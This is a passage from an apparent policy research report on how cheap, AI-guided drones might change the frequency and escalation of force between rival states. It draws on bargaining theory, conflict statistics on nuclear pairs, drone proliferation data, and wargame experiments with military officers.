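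Now cheap drones cut each side's cost of war to 0.05. A will accept any share of the strip above 0.55, and B will concede up to 0.65. The range of deals is a quarter as wide as before, but both sides still prefer every deal in it to war. Two governments that knew each other's position and trusted each other to keep a bargain would have no reason to fight. Fearon measures costs relative to the value of the prize, so if a state came to value the strip four times as much, its end of the range would move just as far as if its cost of war had fallen to a quarter.

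A lower cost of war first changes how A and B divide the strip. If A holds half, then at a cost of 0.2 it would rather keep its half than fight. At a cost of 0.05 it would rather fight, because war is now worth 0.55 to it, so it can credibly demand more. B's sensible response is to give up a little land. Cheap weapons could therefore produce a run of crises and concessions without a war, though bargaining could fail in any of those crises.

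Bargaining can fail when one side doesn't know how much the other will put up with. Suppose A can seize part of a strip of land, leaving B to fight or accept the loss. A knows only that B's cost of war is between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Taking more land gains A more if B accepts, but makes B more likely to fight. If A's own cost is 0.2, it does best to take 0.6 of the strip, which B will accept whatever its cost, so there is no risk of war. If drones cut A's cost to 0.05, A does best to take 0.675. B then fights whenever its own cost is below 0.075, which happens 37.5% of the time. A accepts this risk because the lower cost makes war tolerable enough to gamble on a bigger share.

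If B gets the same drones, so that its cost lies between 0 and 0.05, the risk falls back to zero. On these assumptions, the chance of war is half of (1 − *a*/*m*), where *a* is A's cost of fighting and *m* is the highest cost that A thinks B might face, so only the ratio of the two costs matters. The exact numbers depend on assuming that B's possible costs are evenly spread and that A has a single chance to grab land. More broadly, a weapon that lowers the cost of war for one side is more worrying than one that lowers it for both.

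Fearon shows that A learns nothing when B merely announces how much it is willing to suffer, because a timid B would claim to be tough as well. A learns something only from steps that a timid government would not want to take, such as mobilising troops, and those steps themselves risk war. AI probably adds to what each side is hiding. Analysts can count tanks from satellite pictures, but a drone looks the same whether its recognition software is excellent or poor. A government that demonstrates the software also shows its enemy what to jam or disguise.

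Governments can also know everything about each other and still fight, if neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A wins 68% of the time if it attacks first and 53% if it is attacked, and war costs A and B *a* and *b*, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. To keep A from attacking, a deal must give it a share of more than 0.68 − *a*, and to keep B from attacking, it must give A less than 0.53 + *b*. With costs of 0.2 each, any share between 0.48 and 0.73 will do. With costs of 0.05 each, A needs more than 0.63 and B will accept A getting no more than 0.58, so no deal keeps both from attacking. Peace fails once the advantage of going first, here 0.15, is larger than the two costs added together, which come to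 0.4 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

Cheap drones on both sides were harmless when the problem was A's uncertainty about how much B would lose by fighting, but they are dangerous when each side fears being hit first. The danger depends on whether drones can destroy aircraft or launchers before those can move. Fearon doubts that such fears often cause wars on their own. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more plausible that these fears aggravate other disputes by narrowing the range of workable deals.

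Trust also breaks down when power is shifting. A government may fight now because it expects a stronger rival to impose worse terms later, and no promise from the rival would be believable. The price of war matters surprisingly little in this case. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be A's chances of winning this year and from next year on, and let δ be how much B values next year compared with this one. In Fearon's model, B attacks when

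δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *b*(1 − δ)².

If δ = 0.9, *p*₁ = 0.4, and B's losses from war equal the value of holding the whole strip for two years, B attacks when A's chance of winning is about to rise above roughly 47%. Cutting those losses to a quarter lowers the threshold only to 45%. B's decision depends mostly on the size and speed of the shift in power, and Powell (2006) likewise traces breakdowns in bargaining to large, rapid changes in power. AI could produce such changes because a country can install new guidance software on thousands of drones faster than it can build an air force.

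Fearon models war as a fight in which one side wins everything in dispute, and a raid on a depot is much smaller than that. A raid may even be part of the bargaining, because Fearon counts limited military engagements among the costly steps that make a threat believable. His model is therefore better for judging which changes are dangerous than for predicting how many raids there will be.

### Lives on both sides

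Sparing the attacker's own people lowers *a* and leaves *b* alone, which is the worrying, one-sided case, at least until the rival has drones too. Remote piloting had already achieved most of this, since a Reaper, the large American drone, has no crew aboard to lose, whether or not it carries any AI. But remote piloting spared the attacker's people mainly in fights against militias and weak states that could not jam the pilot's signal. AI guidance that survives jamming extends this advantage to fights against rivals with serious defences. Ground robots may eventually extend it further, to tasks that drones cannot do, such as occupying a village.

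This mechanism is limited because the attacker's losses include those it suffers in retaliation. A rival with no pilot to shoot down can still fire a missile at an airbase or a city. An uncrewed attack on a country that cannot hit back puts almost none of the attacker's people at risk, but in a confrontation between nuclear powers the main danger was never to aircrew. Drones also seem to affect public opinion. Walsh's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* reports survey experiments in which they had "important but nuanced effects" on Americans' support for using force.

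Killing fewer bystanders reduces condemnation of the attacker abroad and makes a strike easier to justify at home. It also lowers the victim's cost of fighting, which makes the victim harder to frighten into giving way. In the land-grab example, if B's highest possible cost halves to 0.1 while A's stays at 0.05, A expects more resistance and takes less land, and the risk of war falls from 37.5% to 25%.

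Unlike remote piloting or laser guidance, software that can tell a missile launcher from a bus could, in principle, call off a bad strike after the drone has lost contact with its operator. Error rates in Ukraine suggest caution, and even a much better system would leave a political problem. The rival sees the attacker's restraint only when a strike goes well, and one drone hitting a school could undo the goodwill from a dozen strikes that killed no civilians. Leaders who approved a raid because they expected no civilian deaths would then face the crisis they had expected to avoid.

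### Price, and threats that are cheap to carry out

In *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (2014), the Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart put the price of a Reaper drone at about $12 million and that of a crewed F-22 fighter at ten times as much. Keeping one American service member in Afghanistan cost $2.1 million a year. Cheaper drones have followed. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, the American company Kratos said it could build several hundred Valkyries, which are drones designed to accompany crewed fighters, a year for $2 million to $5 million each.

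AI lowers the cost of a hit more than the cost of a drone, because it reduces the number of drones needed per target. At about $10,000 per Hornet drone, destroying a target costs $50,000 if it takes five drones and $15,000 if it takes an average of one and a half. But cost seldom stops a rich state from bombing a fuel depot, since a government that spends tens of billions of dollars on its air force can afford the missiles. Cost matters more to poorer states and to any state that wants to keep striking for months.

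Zegart argues that drones make threats believable because a state can easily keep carrying them out. Deterrence theorists have long held that the most believable signals are expensive ones, such as stationing American troops in West Germany during the Cold War. Zegart objects that an expensive commitment shows a willingness to start fighting but not to continue, since voters tire of casualties. A state with drones can credibly threaten to strike "all day long, with no risk to me".

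Zegart thus starts from the same fact as Simmons-Edler's team but predicts the opposite. If cheap force makes threats more believable, the target may give in, and the threatening state may never have to strike. Zegart later surveyed 259 foreign officers studying at American military colleges between 2015 and 2017. Costly threats may be less credible than theorists assumed, according to Stanford FSI's summary of the results, *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*. But the survey measured officers' opinions, and Zegart applies the theory to states with armed drones facing states without them. India and Pakistan both have drones, as do the United States and China. She also expects targets to develop countermeasures.

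Threats to use cheap weapons can be unconvincing. Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto found that drones used in counterterrorism do heavy damage but are poor at conveying clear threats or promises of restraint, according to the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021). People who live under constant surveillance and might be struck at any time have little reason to believe that good behaviour will protect them. Rival governments, unlike terrorist groups, have embassies and hotlines for clearing up misunderstandings. Still, a threat to burn one depot a week shows only that the attacker can afford the drones. A rival that can live without the depots still has to guess whether the attacker would accept real losses over the dispute, and that is the kind of uncertainty that leads to war in Fearon's model.

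### Deniability, and rivals who keep each other's secrets

An attacker can more easily deny responsibility for a charred drone made of commercial parts than for a captured pilot. Deniability reduces the retaliation, sanctions and reputational damage an attacker expects. AI adds only modestly to deniability. A drone that navigates by stored images sends out no signal that could lead investigators to an operator, but neither does one on a pre-programmed route.

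The main objection to the deniability argument is that the victim's government usually knows who attacked. Austin Carson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, starts from this point in *Secret Wars* and offers a theory of why secrecy is still useful, examining powers that secretly joined other countries' wars. In Korea, the Soviet Union secretly sent between 40,000 and 70,000 people to fly and to operate anti-aircraft guns, and Soviet records claim they shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft. American intelligence noticed quickly, and Washington kept quiet.

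Carson's explanation is that both governments feared a larger war. If Washington had announced that Soviet pilots were killing American airmen, the public would have demanded retaliation. By hiding the operation, Moscow also signalled that it wanted to keep the fighting limited. On this theory, an unclaimed drone strike should be less likely to escalate than a claimed one, even when the victim knows who sent it. Carson counts the 2019 and 2020 clashes between Iran and the United States as recent examples in which covert responses signalled a wish to de-escalate.

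Carson's theory correctly predicted both the outcome and the reasoning behind it in 12 of 16 interventions. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), reviewers admired the book but saw limits. John Schuessler suggested that great powers fought in secret over stakes they could accept losing, which would not describe a war over Taiwan. Dan Reiter pointed out that covert operations have to stay fairly small. A drone raid easily fits that limit, but China could not have rescued North Korea in 1950 without a huge and visible army.

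Jessica Weeks pointed out that leaders choose how much risk to run before they choose whether to hide it, and that Carson's theory begins with the second choice. The theory therefore doesn't show whether being able to hide an attack makes leaders more willing to launch one, which is the most important question here. Carson replied that the danger also depends on what opponents and outside powers do, which is true but doesn't answer that question. Carson's evidence also comes from interventions in other people's wars. It was easier to stay silent about Soviet pilots over Korea than it would be about a depot burning in one's own country while people film it. The victim could still decline to name a culprit, and Carson found that governments kept up such open secrets for years.

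*Deterrence by Detection* (Mahnken, Sharp and Kim, 2020) proposes making attacks harder to deny by keeping 92 long-endurance drones over trouble spots such as the Taiwan Strait, the Baltic and the Black Sea, at an operating cost of about $1.4 billion a year. It argues that governments are less likely to act aggressively when they know they are being watched, so the drones would be deliberately easy to see. To be deterred, China or Russia would only have to believe that exposure was likely enough to spoil its plan. Shooting down a drone would itself be evidence of hostile intent.

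AI makes the idea more practical, because analysts could not watch that much video without software to pick out the ships and launchers. Lynch and Morrison (2023), in *Deterrence Through AI-Enabled Detection and Attribution*, go further and treat AI's ability to detect an attack and identify the attacker as a basis for deterrence. If they are right, AI could reduce deniable attacks even as it makes the drones used in them more accurate.

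Exposure matters only if somebody acts on it. A critic in CSIS's *Bad Idea* accepts that deterrence requires detection, but says it also requires good analysis, a credible military response and politicians willing to order one. Trachtenberg (2023) also criticizes the idea in *The Fallacy of "Deterrence by Detection"*. Mahnken et al. cite American photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, film of Iranian ships laying mines in 1987, and footage of the tanker attacks in the Gulf of Oman in 2019. Each time, the pictures came out after the other side had acted, so they helped to justify a response but hadn't prevented the action.

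Deterrence by detection also works against Carson's mechanism. The same images that shame the attacker show the victim's public whom to blame, so the victim's government can no longer pretend not to know. Constant surveillance might therefore reduce the number of deniable attacks but make it harder for the victim's government to ignore those that still happen.

### The belief that leaders are in control

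Leaders act on the risk they perceive. If precision persuades them that they can choose exactly how much pain to inflict, as Park suggests, they will expect a strike to cost them less even when the real cost stays the same. Overconfidence is also more likely to prevent a deal when the costs of war are low. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.55, so their estimates add up to more than 1. If war costs each side 0.2, A wants more than 0.4 of the strip and B will concede up to 0.65, so they can still make a deal. If war costs each side 0.05, A wants more than 0.55 and B will concede only 0.5, so they can't.

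Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had better intelligence, but it couldn't prove its strength without revealing its plans. Fearon says he knows of no clear case in which a government lowered its estimate of its chances of winning because the other side refused to back down.

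AI may feed this overconfidence by giving commanders a map of labelled targets and a ranked list of options, which is far more reassuring than a remote pilot's video feed. But they may still be unable to control what follows. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, warn that it will be harder for people to step in and stop an escalation as armed forces automate more of their decisions. They compare this with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms set off a trillion-dollar fall in share prices over about 36 minutes. No authority can impose a pause on two warring states the way an exchange can halt trading.

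If AI-enabled force gives leaders misplaced confidence, it would raise both the chance that they attack and the chance that the attack escalates. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that leaders feel this confident, since those who distrust the software might hesitate more.

### Scholars who expect no single effect

In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), Erica Lonergan of Columbia University doubts that "military AI" has any single effect on deterrence. She borrows Michael Horowitz's comparison of AI with electricity, a technology that goes into everything, and argues that AI's main features can both strengthen and weaken deterrence. A threat to retaliate automatically may be more believable. But deterrence also requires reassuring a rival that it will be safe if it complies, and a government can't offer that if it can't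 recall its weapons. Speed creates the same problem. Better information should help rivals judge each other correctly, if the algorithms are reliable.

Lonergan also cites two sceptical arguments about AI's abilities. Edward Geist thinks AI may help the side that is hiding as much as the side that is looking, acting as a "fog of war machine" that keeps nuclear forces safe. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay expect AI to streamline planning and logistics without replacing human judgment in battle. If Geist is right, decoys will also fool some of the software meant to make small raids precise, and attackers will often be too confident of a clean strike.

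These doubts are stronger objections to sweeping predictions than to narrow ones. Lonergan focuses on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, whereas the software that steers a drone through jamming does a simpler job and measurably raises hit rates. An effect that varies from place to place can still be large in a particular rivalry. Fearon's model suggests that the risk should grow most where one side gets the cheap weapons well before the other, or where striking first brings a big advantage.

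### How many drone strikes equal two air raids?

Even if each drone strike is less likely than a crewed air raid to set off a larger war, a government that launches enough of them runs the same overall risk. Suppose the chance is 10% for a crewed raid and 2% for a drone strike. Two crewed raids then carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Ten drone strikes carry a risk of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and an eleventh raises it to almost 20%.

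The break-even point depends heavily on the risk per strike, which nobody knows. It is four strikes if each carries a 5% risk, about 21 at 1% and about 42 at 0.5%. A government that would think hard before sending two crewed raids in a year could launch ten drone attacks in two weeks, particularly if it expected to lose nobody and to be able to deny responsibility.

The calculation treats each strike's risk as independent of earlier strikes, but real rivals remember them. If the risk starts at 2% and rises by half a percentage point with each strike, because anger builds up, the total risk passes 19% on the seventh. If the rival instead gets used to the attacks, and each carries nine-tenths of the risk of the one before, the total levels off at about 18%. It then stays below the total for the two air raids, however many drones the government sends.

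## What statistics on rival states show

Political scientists usually try to measure whether rivals use force more often than they used to, and whether it ends worse, by recording whether each pair of states in the world clashed in each year. India and Pakistan in 1999 is one observation, and Tanzania and Turkey in 1999 is another. Most take their clashes from the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, which grades each state's conduct on a five-point scale from no military action, through threats, displays of force and uses of force, to war. A separate scale records battle deaths in seven steps, from none to 1,000 or more. Researchers then use a regression to estimate whether some kinds of pair clash more often or more severely than others, after allowing for factors such as distance, alliances and trade.

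Almost all of this statistical work is about nuclear weapons. It tests the claim behind the stability-instability paradox, that nuclear-armed rivals are unusually ready to use limited force. None of it involves AI, and most of the years it covers came before armed drones spread.

Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, compiled 566,221 yearly observations of pairs of states for 1954 to 2010 and gave each a score that rises with hostility and deaths. In 99.5% of them there was no conflict. The average score was 0.25 for pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons and 0.01 for pairs in which neither did. Only 44 pairs ever had nuclear weapons on both sides, and 25 of those never clashed. Five pairs accounted for about 85% of the conflict in the group, and India and Pakistan alone accounted for about a quarter. The 25-fold difference, like any finding about nuclear rivals, therefore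 depends on a few pairs and doesn't show that nuclear weapons make conflict worse.

### Two studies that disagree

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that when both states had nuclear weapons, war was much less likely but they took more risks in low-level disputes, as the paradox predicts. When only one state had them, both disputes and wars were more likely.

Using methods they considered more appropriate than those in earlier work, Bell and Miller (2015) found in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, nor significantly more or less belligerent at low levels. They also rejected an earlier estimate that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war.

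An estimate that large usually means that a category contains almost no wars, so the model can't measure how rare they are. Bailo and Goldsmith's data include only 1,115 yearly observations of pairs in which both states have nuclear weapons. Suppose ordinary pairs go to war once in 5,000 pair-years (an invented rate). If nuclear weapons made no difference, we would expect about 0.2 wars among the nuclear pairs, so finding none would be unremarkable. The true count may be one, because the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999 killed more than 1,000 people, the usual threshold for a war. In this example, counting Kargil would raise the war rate of nuclear pairs from zero to about four times that of ordinary pairs.

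The choice of comparison group is also a problem. Rauchhaus compared nuclear pairs with every other pair of states in the world, most of which have nothing to fight about. Bell and Miller controlled for past conflict but kept all the pairs. They found that pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but no more war, apparently because states widen their interests after getting the bomb. *Does the bomb really embolden?* (2023) reanalysed their data and traced that result largely to lumping all pairs together. With methods that allow for differences between pairs, the emboldening effect weakened, and nuclear-armed states were less likely to be the target of a dispute. *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025) also suggests that lumping pairs together is a problem. It sorts pairs of states statistically into classes and finds that disputes follow different patterns in each, so an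 average over all pairs may not describe any one class.

Data on crises show a similar pattern. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) examined every international crisis from 1945 to 2000 and corrected for two kinds of selection. It found that opponents of nuclear states held back from violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

### Comparing nuclear pairs with each other

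One way around the comparison problem is to study only nuclear states. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, a working draft by Kroenig and Trager (2015), does this for 1950 to 1992. It counts a pair of states as stable if each could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland by missile, bomber or submarine. Moving from instability to stability was associated with a 950% rise in the probability of a dispute, to 10.5 times as high.

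The theoretical models left open whether low-level clashes would become rarer if AI helped one side find the other's launchers. Kroenig and Trager's evidence suggests they would. But that evidence is 46 disputes, some of which may have been only threats. Their stable group also probably includes the United States and the Soviet Union for most of the period, so the measure may partly reflect the Cold War. And they concede that, on something like the brinkmanship reading, a less stable balance could have the opposite effect by making the weaker state bolder.

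### An imaginary twin for each rivalry

Bailo and Goldsmith's more basic complaint is that scholars probably chose the American-Soviet and Indian-Pakistani rivalries as case studies because both seem to fit the paradox.

To address this, they build an artificial comparison pair for each rivalry, one that never became jointly nuclear. They start with about 20 other pairs of states with similar earlier records of conflict. A program then finds the weighted mix of those pairs that best reproduces the real rivalry's history up to the year both sides had the bomb. They run the mix forward from that year, and any gap that opens between it and the real pair is the estimated effect of nuclear weapons.

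For India and Pakistan, dated as a nuclear pair from 1990, the twin is 57% Egypt and Israel, 32% Greece and Turkey, and most of the rest Nicaragua and Costa Rica. After 1990, conflict between the real pair rose well above the twin's. Conflict between China and India, dated from 1988, stayed near zero, as did their twin's. North Korea and the United States, dated from 2006, had less conflict than their twin, although the data cover only four years after that date. So one case in three fits the paradox. The study also tested limiting the theory to rivalries in which the weaker state cares more about the dispute, a condition drawn from Powell's model. North Korea and Pakistan both meet that condition, but the North Korean case still didn't fit.

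Even the India-Pakistan case, which fits the paradox, is weaker evidence than it looks. Egypt and Israel make up more than half of the twin used for comparison, and they signed a peace treaty in 1979, while India and Pakistan have never made a comparable peace. The scoring also gives any war with at least 1,000 deaths the same top mark for fatalities, and its five-year average puts 1999 above the deadlier wars of 1965 and 1971 because the years before 1999 were also violent. The jump after 1990 therefore shows that India and Pakistan clashed more steadily, as the paradox predicts, but it does not show that they did each other more harm.

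In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) attribute the mixed results to datasets that omit indirect conflict. When they add a measure of it, pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to engage in it. This could be partly because nuclear states tend to be large powers with interests in other countries' wars. If the result holds, though, the standard data have missed some of the limited force that the paradox predicts, and they could easily miss unclaimed drone attacks too.

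### How many states have armed drones?

Statistics on drones are thinner, and sources disagree even about how many states have them. Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) counted 48 states in March 2025, and the group's updated list, *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), has 54 entries. The Australian Army Research Centre puts the number at 118. Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict* counts users instead. It reports that the number of states using drones rose from 16 in 2018 to 40 in 2023, while the number of armed groups that had made at least one drone attack rose from six to 91.

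Much of the disagreement is probably over definitions. Drone Wars UK counts only large, reusable aircraft such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, and excludes one-way attack drones. It lists India, which has one-way drones, only among the states "close to" operating armed drones. A researcher using this list would record India and Pakistan as a pair in which only Pakistan had armed drones.

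Other datasets track sales. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) lists 633 transfers of military drones of every size between 1995 and September 2023. Small Wars Journal's *Africa's Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026) reports on 234 African procurement records covering 1,959 drones, more than half of which date from 2020 or later. These records show who bought what and from whom, but not what the onboard software can do, which changes with each update. SIPRI (2026) describes AI-assisted targeting as routine in current armed conflicts, but no public dataset appears to mark which strikes, or which states' drones, rely on AI. Nobody has therefore been able to estimate statistically how AI affects the frequency or escalation of force between states.

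### Does getting drones lead to more disputes?

*The Small-State Drone Advantage* (Hung 2024), a master's thesis, is the closest thing to a direct test. It examines whether crises involving small states between 2000 and 2020, including crises without violence, became more or less common once one or both sides had armed drones. Hung expected fewer crises but estimated an increase of 0.9 percentage points in the yearly chance of a crisis, which was not statistically significant.

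The margin of error is too wide to conclude that drones make no difference. The 95% range for their effect on the yearly chance of a crisis runs from a fall of about 3.6 percentage points to a rise of about 5.4. That chance was about 4% without drones, so the result is compatible with drones nearly eliminating crises and with drones more than doubling them. Hung suggests that drones may embolden some small states and protect others, so that the effects cancel out. That may be so, but these data cannot distinguish it from no effect at all.

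Because purchase dates are hard to find, Hung treats a state as having drones only from the first time it used them in a conflict. A state that bought drones and deterred its neighbours without ever firing one would count as having none. The period studied also ends just before the market grew rapidly. According to Drone Wars UK, 24 countries have got their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021.

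Statistical work on armed drones is better developed for terrorism than for disputes between states. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* compares countries before and after they acquired armed drones. According to a summary from the MIT Center for International Studies, acquiring them led to about six fewer terrorist attacks and 31 fewer deaths a year, though the summary presents the decline as more certain than its size. The same approach could work for disputes between states, but because terrorists can't respond with an air force, this result is weak evidence about rivals that can. Lin-Greenberg (2022) notes in *Wargame of Drones* that the debate over drones and escalation remains unresolved because there has been limited testing.

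Global totals don't settle the question either. Kempkey and colleagues cite a record 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, which coincides with the spread of drones. But that total includes civil wars. SIPRI also estimates that deaths from armed conflict fell slightly the following year, from 249,000 to 238,000.

### Buying drones because war is coming

States with territorial disputes or terrorism problems are more likely to seek armed drones. Azerbaijan ordered Bayraktar TB2s in June 2020 and went to war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh that autumn. In a regression, the drones might appear to have caused the war, but a government that had already decided to fight would also order drones first, so the dates can't distinguish the two explanations.

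Delayed deliveries could help separate the effect of having drones from the effect of feeling threatened. Drone Wars UK's list includes Angola, whose 2023 order from Turkey stalled for lack of money, and Bosnia, whose donated drones were held up over tax. Neither delay had much to do with how threatened the country felt. If states that received their drones then had more disputes than states still waiting for reasons like these, the drones would be a more plausible cause. There are too few such cases for a study so far, but there will be more.

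### Attacks that never enter the data

Researchers who code disputes between states have to name both states before they can record one. In October 2026 Niger accused Chad of a drone attack on its territory, and Chad denied it. In April 2026 Iran told the UN Security Council that the United Arab Emirates had used drones against Qeshm island, in the Strait of Hormuz. Researchers can at least argue about these cases because a state made an accusation, but they have nothing to record when the victim keeps an attack quiet.

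Conflict datasets can also leave out small attacks. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, another standard source, counts a conflict only if it causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year, so a strike that burns an empty fuel depot doesn't count toward that threshold. The dispute data could include the strike, but with a fatality score of zero however much fuel was lost. Scales that measure severity by deaths will therefore make drone attacks look mild when they destroy property but kill few people.

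Missing attacks have the opposite effect on estimates of escalation, which come out too high. Suppose one state makes 100 drone attacks on another and two of them grow into serious fighting. The researchers compiling the data hear about both of those but only 18 of the others. Their data would show 20 attacks and a 10% chance of escalation, when the real figures are 100 and 2%. Anyone using the data to compare drones with crewed air raids, which are harder to hide, would overestimate the risk of escalation from each drone strike by a factor of five. Multiplying the number of attacks by the chance of escalation would still give the correct number of larger fights, two.

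## Wargames and experiments with officers, the public and language models

Researchers can't observe how a government would respond to the same crisis if it lost a pilot instead of a drone, but they can give people an invented crisis and change one detail for some of them. This method can cover small incidents that conflict datasets miss, and it records the players' reasons as well as their choices. Its weakness is that the players have nothing to lose. Recently, researchers have also used language models, the software behind chatbots, as players.

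### The same crisis with a drone and with a crew

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran the best-known of these experiments to test what he calls remote-controlled restraint, the claim that losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a crew. He expects this because governments retaliate partly to prevent further harm and partly out of anger, which makes people more willing to take risks. Losing a machine does a government little harm and makes few people very angry.

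For *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) ran wargames at Harvard and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in autumn 2017. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each playing a planning cell at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, Dakastan, a fictional American ally, is in a border dispute with its autocratic neighbour, Katunia. Katunian forces shoot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and most of the wreckage lands on Katunia's side. Four teams heard that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three heard that it was an MC-12 Liberty and that its crew of four had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan.

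None of the four drone teams proposed a strike. One moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another wanted a condemnation at the United Nations, fighter escorts for future drones, and threats of sanctions and of force if Katunia attacked again. The third chose a diplomatic protest, a higher alert level and another reconnaissance flight. The fourth chose a show of force near the disputed region. One team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator".

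All three teams that lost a crew proposed strikes. One chose to hit a single anti-aircraft missile site from inside Dakastani airspace. Another chose military hangars, hoping to avoid casualties. The third planned to attack any Katunian forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. Two teams were prepared to send troops into Katunia for the remains, although they knew this would violate international law. On the team that chose the missile site, an Air Force officer argued for moving forces into position first and shooting only if Katunia's behaviour didn't change, but the others overruled the idea.

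The split between the teams is unlikely to be due to chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference, and three of the seven teams were always going to propose strikes, random assignment would put all three in the crewed games only one time in 35. The size of the effect is much less certain. Even if 40% of such teams would strike over a drone, there would be about a 13% chance that four out of four would decline.

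Four Americans die in only one of the two versions, so the versions differ in deaths as well as in whether the aircraft had a crew. Lin-Greenberg separated these two factors in a survey of 158 American military officers. Some officers read that the pilot had been killed, and others that the enemy had captured the pilot or that rescuers had reached the pilot in time. The officers picked one of five responses, scored from 1 to 5: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site that fired. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone, even compared with a crewed aircraft whose pilot survived, so deaths don't fully explain the difference. The average can mislead, though, because moving from sanctions to a show of force counts as much as moving from a show of force to an airstrike, and only the airstrike kills anyone.

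The drone teams were restrained, but they worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected. Several players thought that ignoring the attack would invite another, perhaps against a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg accepts that a state could stop showing restraint if a rival kept shooting down its drones, and that this could happen sooner if the state owned only a few. In a separate wargame, he found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected no retaliation. Restraint may therefore keep each incident small while making incidents more frequent.

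### What a downed Predator leaves open

The players responded to a script and nobody played Katunia's side, so the games recorded only the first move of what would be an exchange. The team that ordered a show of force never found out whether Katunia would back off or shoot down a second aircraft. The "no strikes" result is therefore weak evidence of how the crisis would have ended.

The players were also Americans with a military background. Lin-Greenberg notes that elected officials may care more about public opinion, and he would like to see games with civilians and other nationalities. One player called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", as a country with a large fleet would see it, but an air force with only six might be less willing to lose one.

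The most important limit of these games is that the state deciding whether to retaliate is the one that lost a drone, whereas in the example of the burning fuel depot it is the one that owned the depot. If a government launches ten drones and air defences destroy eight, the games suggest that it won't start a war over the eight. They don't show how the rival will respond to the two that got through, and the chance that a strike sets off a larger war depends mostly on that response.

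The teams also never learned that software had picked a target. A person flies a Predator by remote control. A rival that blamed a faulty algorithm for a strike might treat it as an accident, or might conclude that the attacker had lost control of its weapons and that waiting was dangerous. The games provide no evidence for either reaction.

Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, extends the argument to drone attacks. He argues that they offend a target state's honour less than attacks by crewed forces do, and so provoke less aggressive responses. He also argues that drones collect intelligence that can help prevent a serious conflict. The book draws on wargames, survey experiments and cases of American and Israeli drone operations. Both countries have mostly used drones against much weaker opponents, so some targets may have held back because they had little ability to retaliate.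 That reason for restraint would not apply to India and Pakistan.

Lin-Greenberg named the two halves of his theory in a talk at Boston University in February 2026, according to Vercesi's article *The Remote Revolution* (2026), which has the same title as the book. The "moral hazard effect" is that leaders use force more often when their own people are safe. The "escalation control effect" is that each incident is less likely to grow. In the terms used at the start of this report, he expects *n* to rise and *p* to fall.

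The publisher's summary of the book says the findings "prove conclusively" that drones are far less destabilizing than commonly argued. The findings can't prove this, even if its author is right on both counts, because the break-even calculation depends on how far *n* rises and *p* falls. Seven teams' responses to one shootdown aren't enough to measure either.

### Support for force when no crew is at risk

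The moral hazard effect occurs only if people favour force that they would otherwise have opposed. Lin-Greenberg cites earlier studies of American presidents (Macdonald and Schneider 2017), national security officials (DeJonge Schulman 2018) and the public (Kreps 2014; Walsh and Schulzke 2018), all of which found more support for sending drones than crewed aircraft.

Whether this shows a lower threshold for force depends on what the researchers asked. Suppose 80 people out of 100 would rather send a drone than a jet. That could mean only that drones will replace jets on missions that would happen anyway. To learn whether drones make new missions acceptable, a researcher has to ask one group about a strike by jet and a separate group about the same strike by drone. If 40% of the first group and 55% of the second say yes, then 15 people in every 100 support force only because it is uncrewed.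 (These figures are invented.) Only that added support would lower the threshold. Replacing jets with drones leaves *n* unchanged and may well lower *p*.

Scholars also dispute how much casualties matter to voters. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler (2009) argue that the public cares more about a mission's purpose and its chance of success. If they are right, removing the pilot affects public support less than people assume and accuracy affects it more, because a weapon that usually hits gives voters a reason to expect success. AI guidance would then raise support for strikes even among voters who were never worried about pilots.

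Public opinion probably influences decision-makers. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2020) ran experiments on members of the Israeli parliament, who were more willing to use force when told that the public favoured it. Experiments on ordinary people are also often a fair guide to how officials react. Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experiments on elites and the public. The effects ran in the same direction in over 98% of the pairs and were of similar size in almost 90%. Nuclear weapons are an exception, as several studies and a recent British experiment have found large gaps between elites and the public.

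### Threats that a computer would carry out

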